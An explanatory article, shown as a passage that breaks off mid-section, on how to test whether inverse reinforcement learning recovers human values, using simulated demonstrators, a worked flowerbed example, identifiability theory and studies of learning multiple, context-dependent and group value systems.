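# Testing Whether Inverse Reinforcement Learning Recovers Human Values in Simulated Environments

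## Why learned values are tested in simulation, and what a test consists of

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a numerical score for good and bad outcomes, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. IRL starts from recorded behaviour and tries to work out the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, had two uses in mind, teaching machines skills by example and finding out what a natural system is optimising. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, discuss the more ambitious idea that AI systems could learn human values this way, which they associate mainly with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Using IRL for this purpose requires checking that the inferred values are right,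 but nobody can look up a person's values to compare.

In this research, "values" means a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing that can happen. This is a simplification. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that human motivation does not reduce entirely to preferences or utility functions. That objection matters again when simulated people stand in for real ones.

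### States, actions and rewards

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has states (the situations a person can be in), actions (what the person can do there), transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another), a reward at each step, and a discount factor (a number that makes later rewards count for less). For someone driving a car, the states might be the car's locations and orientations, and the actions might be the signals to the steering wheel and brake.

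A policy is a rule, possibly involving chance, for choosing actions in each state. The return is the total reward, usually discounted, over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. A sensible policy is designed to increase the return rather than the next reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains this through the value of a state, which is the reward expected from there onwards. A state may give little immediate reward and still have a high value because of where it leads.

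An IRL problem consists of an MDP with the reward missing and a record of a demonstrator's states and actions. The learner is the program that has to infer the missing reward.

In an invented example, a person receives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal, loses 1 for each step, and loses 5 for crossing a flowerbed. There are two paths to the goal, and rewards are not discounted.

| Path | Goal | Steps | Flowerbed | Return |
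|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, across the bed | 10 | −2 | −5 | 3 |
| Detour, around it | 10 | −4 | 0 | 6 |

The learner is given the values of the goal and the steps, but has to infer the flowerbed penalty from the paths the person takes.

If the penalty is f, the short path returns 8 − f and the detour returns 6, so the detour is better whenever f is above 2. If the learner assumes the person chooses perfectly, it can infer from a detour only that f is at least 2; values of 2.5 and 500 explain the detour equally well. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, work through a similar example, a small grid with a rug on the way to the goal. One demonstrated path around the rug rules out every reward function under which the rug is good or the goal is bad, because the person could have walked over the rug or stopped short of the goal instead. If the person only picks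 the better of two paths that both reach the goal, the choice gives no information about the goal, so what the learner can infer from a path depends on which other paths were available.

### Boltzmann rationality

Real walkers sometimes cut across the flowers even though they would rather not have. The learner therefore needs a demonstrator model, an assumption about how a person turns a reward into behaviour, and the usual choice is Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational person picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β (beta) is zero or more. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the person approaches perfect choice. The options can be single actions, as they are for Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, or whole paths, as they are for Jeon and colleagues. With whole paths, the flowerbed example gives

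P(detour) = exp(6β) / [exp(6β) + exp((8 − f)β)]

For f = 5, the person takes the detour half the time at β = 0, about 82% of the time at β = 0.5, 95% at β = 1 and 99.8% at β = 2.

The walker's mistakes help the learner estimate the penalty. The log-odds of the detour, the natural logarithm of detours divided by crossings, should equal β(f − 2). If the learner knows that β is 1 and observes 95 detours in 100 walks, it gets ln(95/5) ≈ 2.94 and hence a penalty f of about 4.9. A flawless walker would have taken the detour all 100 times, and the learner could have inferred only that the penalty was above 2. Chan and colleagues proved more generally that in some families of two-action problems, the perfectly rational policy carries no information about the reward, while the Boltzmann-rational policy is enough to identify the correct candidate.

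When the learner has only a few walks to learn from, it does better to assign probabilities to several penalties and update them by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each penalty's prior probability by the probability of the observed path under that penalty, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose penalties of 0, 2 and 5 are equally likely at first and β is 1. After a single detour, their probabilities are 7.6%, 31.8% and 60.6%.

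This inference depends on β. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that doubling every reward and halving β leaves behaviour unchanged, so choices reveal only the product of the two. In the flowerbed example, the known goal and step values fix the scale of the rewards, but the learner can still infer only β(f − 2) from choices between these two paths. A learner that assumed β was 0.5 would infer a penalty of nearly 8 from the same 95 detours. Watching the person choose between a long and a short path with no flowers on either would let the learner estimate β separately.

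Pitis traces the formula to work by Luce in 1959 and derives it from a handful of axioms. The central axiom is that the relative odds of two options should not depend on what other options are available. The same paper includes a proof that expected return never falls as β rises, which supports reading β as a measure of how well the person chooses. (On the flowerbed map, expected return climbs from 4.5 at β = 0 to about 5.9 at β = 1, and the maximum is 6.) But the axiom about odds makes the model break down when some options are nearly identical. In Pitis's example, a question has eleven equally good answers, ten of them paraphrases of each other, and the formula gives those ten a combined probability of about 91%. Similarly, if the flowerbed map has ten nearly identical ways of crossing the bed instead of one, the detour's share at β = 1 drops from 95% to 67%, though the person minds the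 flowers exactly as much as before. Anyone who builds a test on whole paths therefore has to decide which paths count as different.

### Copying behaviour and learning the reward behind it

A simpler way to use demonstrations is to copy them. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, without using a reward. Gammelli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A cloned policy may reproduce a right turn at one intersection, but it has no example to follow at an intersection the expert never visited. IRL could instead learn that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which is useful on any street. Cloned policies also drift, because small errors carry the robot into situations missing from the demonstrations, where it makes larger errors.

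Suppose a gardener moves the flowerbed so that it lies across the longer path. A robot that has only learned to take the longer path now tramples the flowers and gets a return of 1, while a robot whose learned reward attaches the penalty to the flowers takes the short path and gets 8. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's description of this advantage, that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

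That theory holds only under certain conditions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) compared IRL with behaviour cloning on random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, using a simulated expert whose reward was known. After 100 demonstrations, each method was tested on 1,000 unseen sets of transition probabilities. The score was the worst loss under the expert's true reward, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. With uniformly diverse training environments, IRL from a single environment scored 18.2, worse than behaviour cloning at 15.1, while IRL that cycled through all ten environments scored 3.2. In a second, more uneven collection, cycling through the environments barely beat cloning (19.6 against 20.0), and the loss fell to 12.6 only when the demonstration environments were carefully selected.

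Imitation can also work to some extent. RIME, a method that imitates experts across varied environments, scored 4.9 in the uniform collection but did worse in the uneven one, at 24.5. However, a single copied policy responds the same way in a given state even when the surroundings have changed, so it cannot trade off a longer walk against a spoiled flowerbed. To do that, an agent needs a reward learned from demonstrations varied enough to determine the parts of it that matter.

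Good performance does not prove that the learner has found the expert's reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their algorithm would perform nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it might not recover that reward. This result is useful for getting a robot to repeat a task, but checking whether a system has understood a person's values requires examining the reward it learned.

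### Why the person has to be simulated

Checking a learned reward requires knowing the true reward, and nobody knows that for real people. Chan and colleagues considered an alternative to simulation: recruiting human subjects with various irrationalities and measuring how well a learner recovers what they want. But experimenters cannot choose which irrationality a subject has, and people show a mix of them, some still undiscovered. Experimenters also cannot observe a subject's reward directly. They could collect pairs of behaviour and reward from the subjects and ask the learner to predict the reward from the behaviour, but they would have to infer those rewards from either the subjects' behaviour or what the subjects say about themselves. If the experimenters were wrong about the biases affecting either source, they would never find out.

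A learned reward can predict a person's behavior accurately and still misrepresent their values. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict correctly 99% of the time. A system that infers the goal could score 100%, but minor errors in how it models the plan may pull it below 99%, making it less accurate than the system that is wrong about the person's values. In another of their examples, a person walks to a café that has already closed, and a learner that assumes the person knew the opening hours may infer that they like walks. With a real person, the record of the walk is not enough to determine whether they like walks or thought the café was open.

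When the demonstrator is a simulated person, the tester writes that person's reward, called the ground-truth reward, and can compare the learned reward with it. The tester also writes the planner, the rule by which the demonstrator turns the reward into behaviour, and so can introduce biases one at a time and at a chosen strength.

The drawback of simulation is that the person is invented. A learner might do well on simulated walkers and badly on real ones, and more simulation of the same kind would not expose the problem. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) tests simulated biases but also includes an experiment with real human data. In that experiment, the researchers hold the recorded human policy fixed and gradually move the learner's model of the demonstrator towards it.

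### The parts of a test

The tester chooses a ground-truth reward and an environment, then has a simulated demonstrator act on that reward. The tester gives the learner the behaviour but not the reward, and compares the learned reward with the original. The tester then changes something and repeats the test. In the flowerbed example, the tester sets the penalty at 5, generates 100 walks from a Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1, gives the learner the walks, the map and the values of the goal and steps, and compares the learner's answer of 4.9 with the true 5.

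Even a small experiment involves more decisions than that. Chan and colleagues generated 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions each. Three of the states gave a reward on leaving, at one of four levels, which made 64 possible reward functions. The simulated demonstrators produced records of 3, 15 or 30 steps, ten for every starting state. The learner then did exact Bayesian updating over all 64 candidates, so that the researchers could attribute a poor result to the demonstrator's behaviour rather than to errors in inference. They scored the learner by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward. In the three-candidate version of the flowerbed problem, one detour lowers the log loss from 1.10 to 0.50.

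Other testers use different scores. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) uses both the squared error on the reward's numbers and a normalised form of regret, the ground-truth return lost by following a policy instead of the best available one. The two scores can give different results. A learned penalty of 3 has a squared error of 4 but zero regret on the original map, because 3 is enough to make a walker go round the flowers.

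Depending on what they want to find out, testers can change only the learner between runs, or they can change the demonstrator. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) compared learners on a benchmark of random gridworlds, which are maps of square cells with rewards in some of them. They scored each learner by having an optimal planner act on the learned reward, then measuring its true return as a percentage of the maximum. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reran the benchmark with a new method added, reusing as much of the original code as possible. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* instead varies the demonstrator, starting with Boltzmann-rational behaviour and making it increasingly biased.

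A test can also change the environment. Shah and colleagues kept the rewards, moved the walls and measured how well the inferred reward and planner predicted the demonstrator's actions on the new maps. Accurate prediction was hard partly because several actions are often equally good, so a wrong prediction does not always mean a wrong reward. On the flowerbed map, lengthening the detour to eight steps is enough to reveal an error in the learned penalty. The detour now returns 2 and the short path still returns 3, so crossing the bed is best. A robot with the learned penalty of 4.9 crosses. A robot with the penalty of nearly 8, from the learner that misjudged β, still takes the detour and earns 1 less than it could, although it behaved faultlessly on the original map.

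## Decide what counts as recovering the reward

Before running a test, the tester needs a rule for deciding whether the learned reward is good enough. Requiring it to match the ground-truth reward number for number is the wrong standard, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour. In the flowerbed example, a walker who never makes mistakes takes the detour at any penalty above 2. If the tester built in a penalty of 5 and the learner estimates 7, the error isn't evidence of a flaw in the learner, since both values fit the walks equally well and an estimate of 5 would have been correct only by luck.

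The tester therefore has to decide in advance which differences between the two rewards matter. That depends partly on what the behaviour could reveal and partly on what someone will use the learned reward for.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins by working out all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call this collection the consistent reward set. For a policy π,

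CRS(π) = {R : π is optimal under R}

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as steps taken and flowers crossed, every action the person passed over gives one linear inequality on the weights. The consistent reward set is the region where all the inequalities hold. In the flowerbed example, let d be the penalty for each step and f the penalty for crossing the bed. The detour is two steps longer, so taking it implies only that f ≥ 2d, regardless of the reward for reaching the goal.

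Setting d and f to zero also satisfies this inequality. If nothing earns any reward, all policies have the same return, so every policy is optimal, including the one the learner observed. The all-zero reward therefore belongs to the consistent reward set in every environment, whatever the person does. But an agent that optimises it has no reason to avoid the flowers.

A penalty of exactly 2 has a similar defect when steps cost 1. It makes the two paths equally good, so it is consistent with the detour but would also let a robot cross the bed. Brown and colleagues exclude such cases by defining a stricter aligned reward set. Writing OPT(R) for all the policies that are optimal under R, they require a reward R′ to satisfy

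OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R)

Everything optimal under the learned reward must also be optimal under the true one. The all-zero reward and the penalty of 2 both fail, while a penalty of 2.01 passes. Testers can apply this rule because they know R.

The learner has no access to R, so it needs a rule for choosing from the consistent set. The Gradient describes two of Ng and Russell's preferences, one for rewards that clearly separate the observed policy from its alternatives and one for small rewards. In the flowerbed example, the first leads to the largest penalty the learner is allowed to consider and the second to a penalty just big enough to explain the detour, so either would give 5 only by coincidence.

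### Differences that change nothing

Some changes to a reward function leave a person's ranking of policies unchanged. To describe them, let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, and let γ be the discount factor.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same number k > 0:

R₂(s, a, s′) = k · R₁(s, a, s′)

Potential shaping gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the discounted potential of the new state while subtracting that of the old one:

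R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the flowerbed example, where γ is 1, suppose the bed has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has 0. The original reward subtracts 5 when the walker steps onto the bed, while the shaped reward subtracts 5 when the walker steps off it. Crossing still returns 3 and the detour still returns 6. As long as no walk ends on the bed, every possible walk has the same return under both rewards, although an exact comparison of the rewards would show two errors of 5.

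S′-redistribution covers changes that keep the average reward for each action the same:

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)]

The average is over the next state S′, using the environment's transition probabilities. Suppose a walker on a narrow path beside the flowers stumbles into them on one step in four. A penalty of 8 for each stumble lowers the reward by an average of 2 per step, the same as a flat penalty of 2 for each step on that path. The two rewards rank all policies alike as long as the walker stumbles at that rate.

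In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that two rewards order all policies alike in an environment if and only if some combination of these three transformations turns one into the other. The transformations preserve the ordering because scaling multiplies every policy's return by the same positive number, shaping adds the same amount to every return, and redistribution does not affect expected return.

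The other direction relies on describing a policy by a list of how often it makes each possible transition, with later transitions counting for less. The policy's expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that transition, so it is a linear function of the list. If two linear functions rank all the achievable lists in the same order, they can differ on those lists only by a positive multiple and a constant. Any remaining difference between the rewards has no effect on how policies compare, and shaping and redistribution account for all such differences. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses this result to build distances between rewards that ignore differences that don't change how policies rank.

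How closely a learner can recover the reward, even with unlimited data, depends on the demonstrator. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. It generally does not identify the ordering of policies either. A learner can infer more about the reward from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. Skalse and Abate proved that if the learner models such a demonstrator correctly, complete knowledge of the policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, which is enough to order policies correctly.

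Giving a learner some of the true reward values can make a wrong β harmful. A learner that infers every reward can make up for a wrong β by scaling them all, which is also harmless. But the tester had fixed the values of the goal and the steps for the flowerbed learner, so when it assumed a β of 0.5 instead of 1, it could not double every reward. The whole error went into the penalty, which it inferred to be nearly 8.

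*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, besides shaping, the learner also cannot detect changes to rewards that the demonstrator has no chance of encountering. For example, if neither path passes a pond, we can't learn from the walks whether the walker likes ponds.

Researchers who need a single answer can add a normalisation constraint, a rule that picks one of the equivalent rewards, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does. For the flowerbed, the rule might be that penalties always apply on entering a place. The rule is a convention, not evidence about the walker, so a tester who compares individual reward values should first put the ground-truth reward into the same form.

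### Choose a target to suit the use

There are three reasonable targets for a learned reward, and they forgive different errors.

| Target | Permitted differences | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Same optimal behaviour in one environment | Any that leave the same actions optimal | Repeating a task where the learner observed it |
| Same ordering of policies in that environment | Scaling, shaping and redistribution | Choosing among imperfect options there |
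| Same behaviour across many environments | Scaling and shaping, if the discount factor stays the same | Acting on someone's values in new situations |

Matching optimal behaviour is enough for a robot that will always walk the same map and find the best path. A learned penalty of 3 meets that standard. But suppose the robot can also stop at a bench on the way, for a return of 4. Under the true penalty, the detour (6) beats the bench (4), which beats crossing the bed (3). Under a penalty of 3, crossing returns 5 and beats the bench, so if someone closes the detour, the robot will trample the flowers. The ordering of policies also matters when training stops short of the optimum, because the robot may then be choosing among imperfect policies.

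Getting the ordering right in one environment does not guarantee good behaviour in another. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid on which the agent slips. An attempt to move right takes it right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. One reward gives 1 for any rightward movement and −1 for any leftward movement. Another could instead give −1 for a straight move right and 2 for a diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery grid, each attempted move earns the same average under both rewards. Trying to go right, for example, earns (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second. But on a grid where the agent doesn't slip, an agent maximising the second reward would go left.

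Their general result is that, however small the change in transition probabilities, some rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well disagree as much as possible in the new environment. Changing the discount factor has a similar effect. Suppose the person discounts by 0.9 per step, and the learner adds 90 to the reward for the first leg of a route and subtracts 100 from the second. For the person these changes cancel, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. A robot that discounts by 0.95 would value the route 5 lower, because 90 − 0.95 × 100 = −5. Larger adjustments would produce a larger distortion.

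These are worst cases, and the ground-truth reward in a given test may be far from one. A tester can also rule some of them out by requiring that rewards depend only on the state and the action, not on where the action leads. Redistribution on its own is then impossible. Shaping can still cause trouble, because in such rewards the learner has to average the potential over the old transition probabilities. The restriction also helps only if the true reward has that form, which a tester can ensure for a simulated person but not for a real one.

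Learning from several environments reduces ambiguity about the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that sufficiently different environments can guarantee transfer even when they do not fully determine the reward.

A test of whether a system has learned someone's values should look for agreement across many environments. Nobody can test every environment, so the tester has to specify a family of them and how much regret is acceptable.

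For the flowerbed, the family might consist of maps with detours of any whole number of steps. A detour of n steps returns 10 − n, while crossing still returns 10 − 2 − 5 = 3. A walker with the true reward therefore prefers detours of up to six steps, is indifferent at seven, and crosses the bed when the detour is longer. Any learned penalty strictly between 4 and 6 gives zero regret on all these maps. This range is much narrower than "above 2", but it still allows values other than the true penalty of 5.

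### Values and mistakes are hard to separate

So far, the learner has known how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when the learner has to infer this as well as the reward. They define a planner p as a function that takes a reward R and produces a policy, and call a pair (p, R) compatible with the observed policy if p(R) equals that policy.

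Every reward R belongs to some compatible pair, because a planner can ignore R and always produce the observed behaviour. More troublingly, a planner that responds to the reward backwards can also produce that behaviour. A rational planner chooses the path with the highest return, and an anti-rational planner chooses the one with the lowest. If R is the flowerbed reward, −R reverses every sign, so reaching the goal gives −10, each step gives +1 and crossing the bed gives +5.

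| Planner and reward | Short path | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, R | 3 | 6 | Detour, the highest |
| Anti-rational, −R | −3 | −6 | Detour, the lowest |

The two walkers take the same path, although the first hates trampling flowers and the second loves it. Moving the flowerbed does not help tell them apart. When it lies across the longer path, the returns under R are 8 for the short path and 1 for the long one, and under −R they are −8 and −1. The first walker picks the highest return under R and the second picks the lowest return under −R, so both take the short path. The same holds on every map, because the path with the highest return under R always has the lowest return under −R. Adding random mistakes does not help either, because a Boltzmann formula gives the same probabilities with −β and −R as with β and R. Most learners avoid this problem by requiring β to be zero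 or more, but that is an assumption about people, not something learned from the data.

A robot that mistakenly accepted −R and maximised it on the original map would take the short path across the flowers. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that, without any assumptions about the planner, every policy a robot could follow has at least half the largest regret possible under some possible reward.

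Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. By this measure, a preference for simpler explanations gives little reason to attribute the walks to a sensible person who dislikes trampling rather than an anti-rational flower-lover. The anti-rational account is barely longer, since its program needs only two extra instructions, to reverse the planner and to reverse the reward.

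Some useless explanations are even simpler. One pairs an all-zero reward with a planner that reproduces the observed policy. Another pairs a planner that always chooses the action with the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person did. Any compatible pair contains enough information to generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy, and these two come close to that limit.

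A realistic account of a person has to specify more, such as how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so a realistic account includes judgements that the behaviour does not settle. The paper supports its conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex than useless ones with arguments like these, but does not prove it. The results about simplicity also require a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language that gives the true explanation the shortest program. Such a language would be of little use to a learner, because its designer would already have to know the true explanation.

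Other ways of measuring complexity do not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time as well as program length does not solve the problem. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but argue that one could meet this requirement by combining different useless explanations for different states.

### Assumptions and other evidence

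People can judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions that cannot come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A learner could use them too. For example, assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the anti-rational walker. The learners that Shah and colleagues compared also needed either an assumption that the person was close to rational or some practice tasks with known rewards.

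Evidence about how someone reached a decision could also help tell rewards apart. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house that only one possible hand can beat. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident play that he holds the winning hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call. Someone who could read her decision procedure could tell which reward she has by checking whether she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are bad.

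This works only if the quantities in the procedure mean what their labels suggest, and a human brain has no such labels. In practice, a researcher would watch Alice play other hands or ask her what she wanted. Both kinds of evidence require assumptions, the first about how she plays and the second about her honesty and self-knowledge. Extra evidence is still valuable, because assuming that people usually answer such questions truthfully may be safer than assuming that they play poker rationally.

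A good fit to the behaviour cannot replace these assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a maximum-entropy model can fit any policy that gives every action some chance. This model is closely related to Boltzmann rationality and assumes that the person trades off reward against keeping their choices random. It yields a reward for any such policy, but that reward may not be the person's own if they do not choose the way the model assumes.

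### State what the learner was given

These assumptions are easy to overlook in a simulation, because the tester wrote the planner and can give the learner a correct description of it. In the flowerbed test, the tester gave the learner the map, the values of the goal and the steps, the Boltzmann formula and the correct β, and told it there was no discounting, so the learner had only one number to infer. Its answer of 4.9 is evidence that the inference works when all of this information is correct, but a real walker would not supply any of it.

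Testers should therefore list what they gave the learner alongside the pass criterion: the planner, the transition probabilities, the discount factor, any known rewards, and any restriction or preference the learner applies when several rewards fit. The transition probabilities and discount factor need particular care because Skalse and Abate found that even slight errors in either can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Testers should also list any preference for simple rewards, because it will look successful whenever the reward they build in happens to be simple.

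For the flowerbed, a complete criterion might require the learned penalty to produce zero regret for detours of every length, given the map, the goal and step values, no discounting and a Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1. If the tester then builds a second walker with −R and −β but doesn't tell the learner which walker produced the walks, the learner will have the same map and walks in both cases, and no answer will be right for both walkers.

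## Choose the values to build into the test

The flowerbed walker's reward depends on reaching the goal, saving steps and sparing the flowers, and the learner has to infer only one of the three weights. A learner could do this well and still misread someone who refuses to do certain things no matter what they would gain, or whose priorities change between town and country. To find such errors, the tester has to build these features into the ground-truth reward.

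### Several values in conflict

Two drivers who choose different routes may disagree about what counts as sustainable travel, or they may agree about that and differ in how much they care. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat these as separate problems. Their learner first infers a grounding, which scores how well each option serves each value in a particular setting. It then infers a person's value system, meaning the weights that person gives to the values. With m values, the reward for person j is

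R_j(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + w_mR_m(s, a)

In their example, a short route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability values the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway at 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. The driver therefore takes the highway, even though the city route is more efficient. A learner that inferred only that the driver ranks efficiency above sustainability would predict the wrong route.

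Optimal behaviour does not determine how the rejected options rank, and that ranking matters as soon as another value counts against the favourite. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore learned the grounding from pairs of trajectories, each with a number for how much better one served the value, instead of from demonstrations. They used IRL only for the weights.

The method was tested in two simulated settings. In one, firefighters weigh professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives above all else). The learned weights came within 0.002 of the true ones. In the other, called Roadworld, drivers choose routes through 714 road segments adapted from a map of Shanghai. The learner reproduced the drivers' routes exactly but got some of the weights wrong. The table gives the weights for three of the ten drivers, in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

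| True weights | Learned weights | Random route pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |

The first driver places no weight on sustainability, yet the learner gave it a weight of 0.148. On this map, faster roads also save fuel, so weight can move between efficiency and sustainability without changing the best route. This error would matter if the city opened a fast road where cars burned a lot of fuel. A tester can expose the error by putting such a road in a held-out environment, and can help the learner avoid it by including similar roads in some of the demonstrations.

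These tests made the learner's task easier than it would be in practice. The researchers gave it the exact frequencies with which each driver's policy visited each road, whereas a real learner would have only a limited number of trips to learn from. All the drivers also agreed on what each value meant.

### Limits that hold at any price

In a weighted sum, enough of one value always makes up for a loss in another, but some people have limits they will not cross for any gain. For example, the walker might refuse to step on a bird's nest in the flowerbed, whatever the reward. The tester can build this in by removing that step from the simulated walker's options and letting the walker maximise reward over the rest.

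A learner that watches this walker take detours may infer a penalty of, say, 100 for trampling the nest. To check this, the tester closes the detour, lets the walker stay at home for a return of 0, and raises the reward for the goal from 10 to 1,000. Crossing now returns 1,000 − 2 − 100 = 898 under the learned reward, so a robot maximizing that reward tramples the nest, while the walker stays at home. If the goal were still worth 10, any penalty above 8 would keep the robot at home too, and the test would not reveal the mistake.

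A penalty above 998 would pass this test, and in any family of environments with bounded rewards some penalty is large enough. But a large penalty may not match a strict limit when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a path beside the nest saves one step, but the walker slips into the nest once in 10,000 walks. A penalty of 2,000 lowers the expected reward by only 0.2 per walk, so the robot takes the path. Whether that is an error depends on how much risk the walker's limit allows, which the tester has to decide when writing the limit. The tester should also tell the learner that some acts may be off limits, because no finite record of refusals can distinguish a strict limit from a very large penalty.

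### Values that depend on context

The weights in Roadworld are the same everywhere. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest future work on drivers who generally favour efficiency but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas. A tester could give a driver an efficiency weight of 0.9 on open roads and 0.3 in dense districts, then offer the same trade-off in both. With the scores from the two-route example, the driver would choose the faster option on open roads and the cleaner one in dense districts, because the choice changes at an efficiency weight of about 0.73. A learner with one fixed set of weights must get one of these two choices wrong.

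*A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) presents a more flexible method that lets the reward vary with context and learns it from observed trips. But this flexibility allows a different error. If every dense district in the demonstrations also has a low speed limit, the learner may tie the change in reward to the speed limit instead of density. Testing it on a held-out map where a road with a high speed limit runs through a dense district would show which of the two it had learned.

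### People who weigh the same values differently

Suppose two Boltzmann-rational walkers with β = 1 have flowerbed penalties of 1 and 9. On the original map, the first takes the detour 27% of the time and the second 99.9%. A learner that pools equal numbers of their walks and assumes they came from one walker finds detours in 63% of them and infers a penalty of about 2.5, which matches neither walker's penalty nor their average of 5. On a map where the detour takes six steps, a robot using the pooled reward crosses the flowerbed, which leaves the second walker 5 units of reward worse off than the detour would.

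Later work tries to find the groups. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 firefighters with five different sets of weights and 28 drivers with 14 sets. Their algorithm used the agents' comparisons of pairs of trajectories to sort the agents into groups. It found four groups of firefighters in eight of ten runs and five in the other two, but only four to six groups of drivers. The value systems it learned for the groups still matched their members' preferences on about 97% of test comparisons for the firefighters and 91% for the drivers.

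Finding fewer groups can be acceptable, because people with similar weights may agree about nearly every choice, and the method is designed to favour a few distinct groups. But an average can hide a small group whose values the learner has failed to capture. Since the tester knows every simulated agent's weights, they can also report the agreement for the worst-represented agent. They can score the grounding separately too. For the drivers, the learned meaning of comfort matched only 75% of the agents' comparisons, so some of the error came from getting the meaning of a value wrong rather than its weight.

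An earlier study, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), analysed real choices by 388 people in Switzerland, who had each chosen between two train journeys nine times. A single value system for everyone put 99% of the weight on comfort and matched 80.7% of the choices. Dividing people into three groups, each with its own value system, raised the match to 84.5%. About 262 people still appeared to care mostly about comfort, about 88 about time and 38 about cost. The time group contained more than twice the overall share of business travellers, which makes the grouping plausible.

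The weight on comfort is harder to trust. The researchers defined a journey as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and a shorter gap between trains. In the 28% of cases where these two criteria conflicted, they left the learner's comfort score unconstrained, and they suspect that the learner adjusted it to fit people's choices. "Comfort" may therefore include other things the travellers cared about. With simulated travellers, a tester could check this by comparing the learned definition of comfort with the one built in.

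### Rewards taken from human judgements

Testers can take some of the numbers from human ratings. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office or giving a customer the table they had reserved. For each of ten qualities, 20 people rated every action from 0 to 100. The qualities were morality, compassion, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, enjoyability, difficulty, effect on social status, and effect on popularity.

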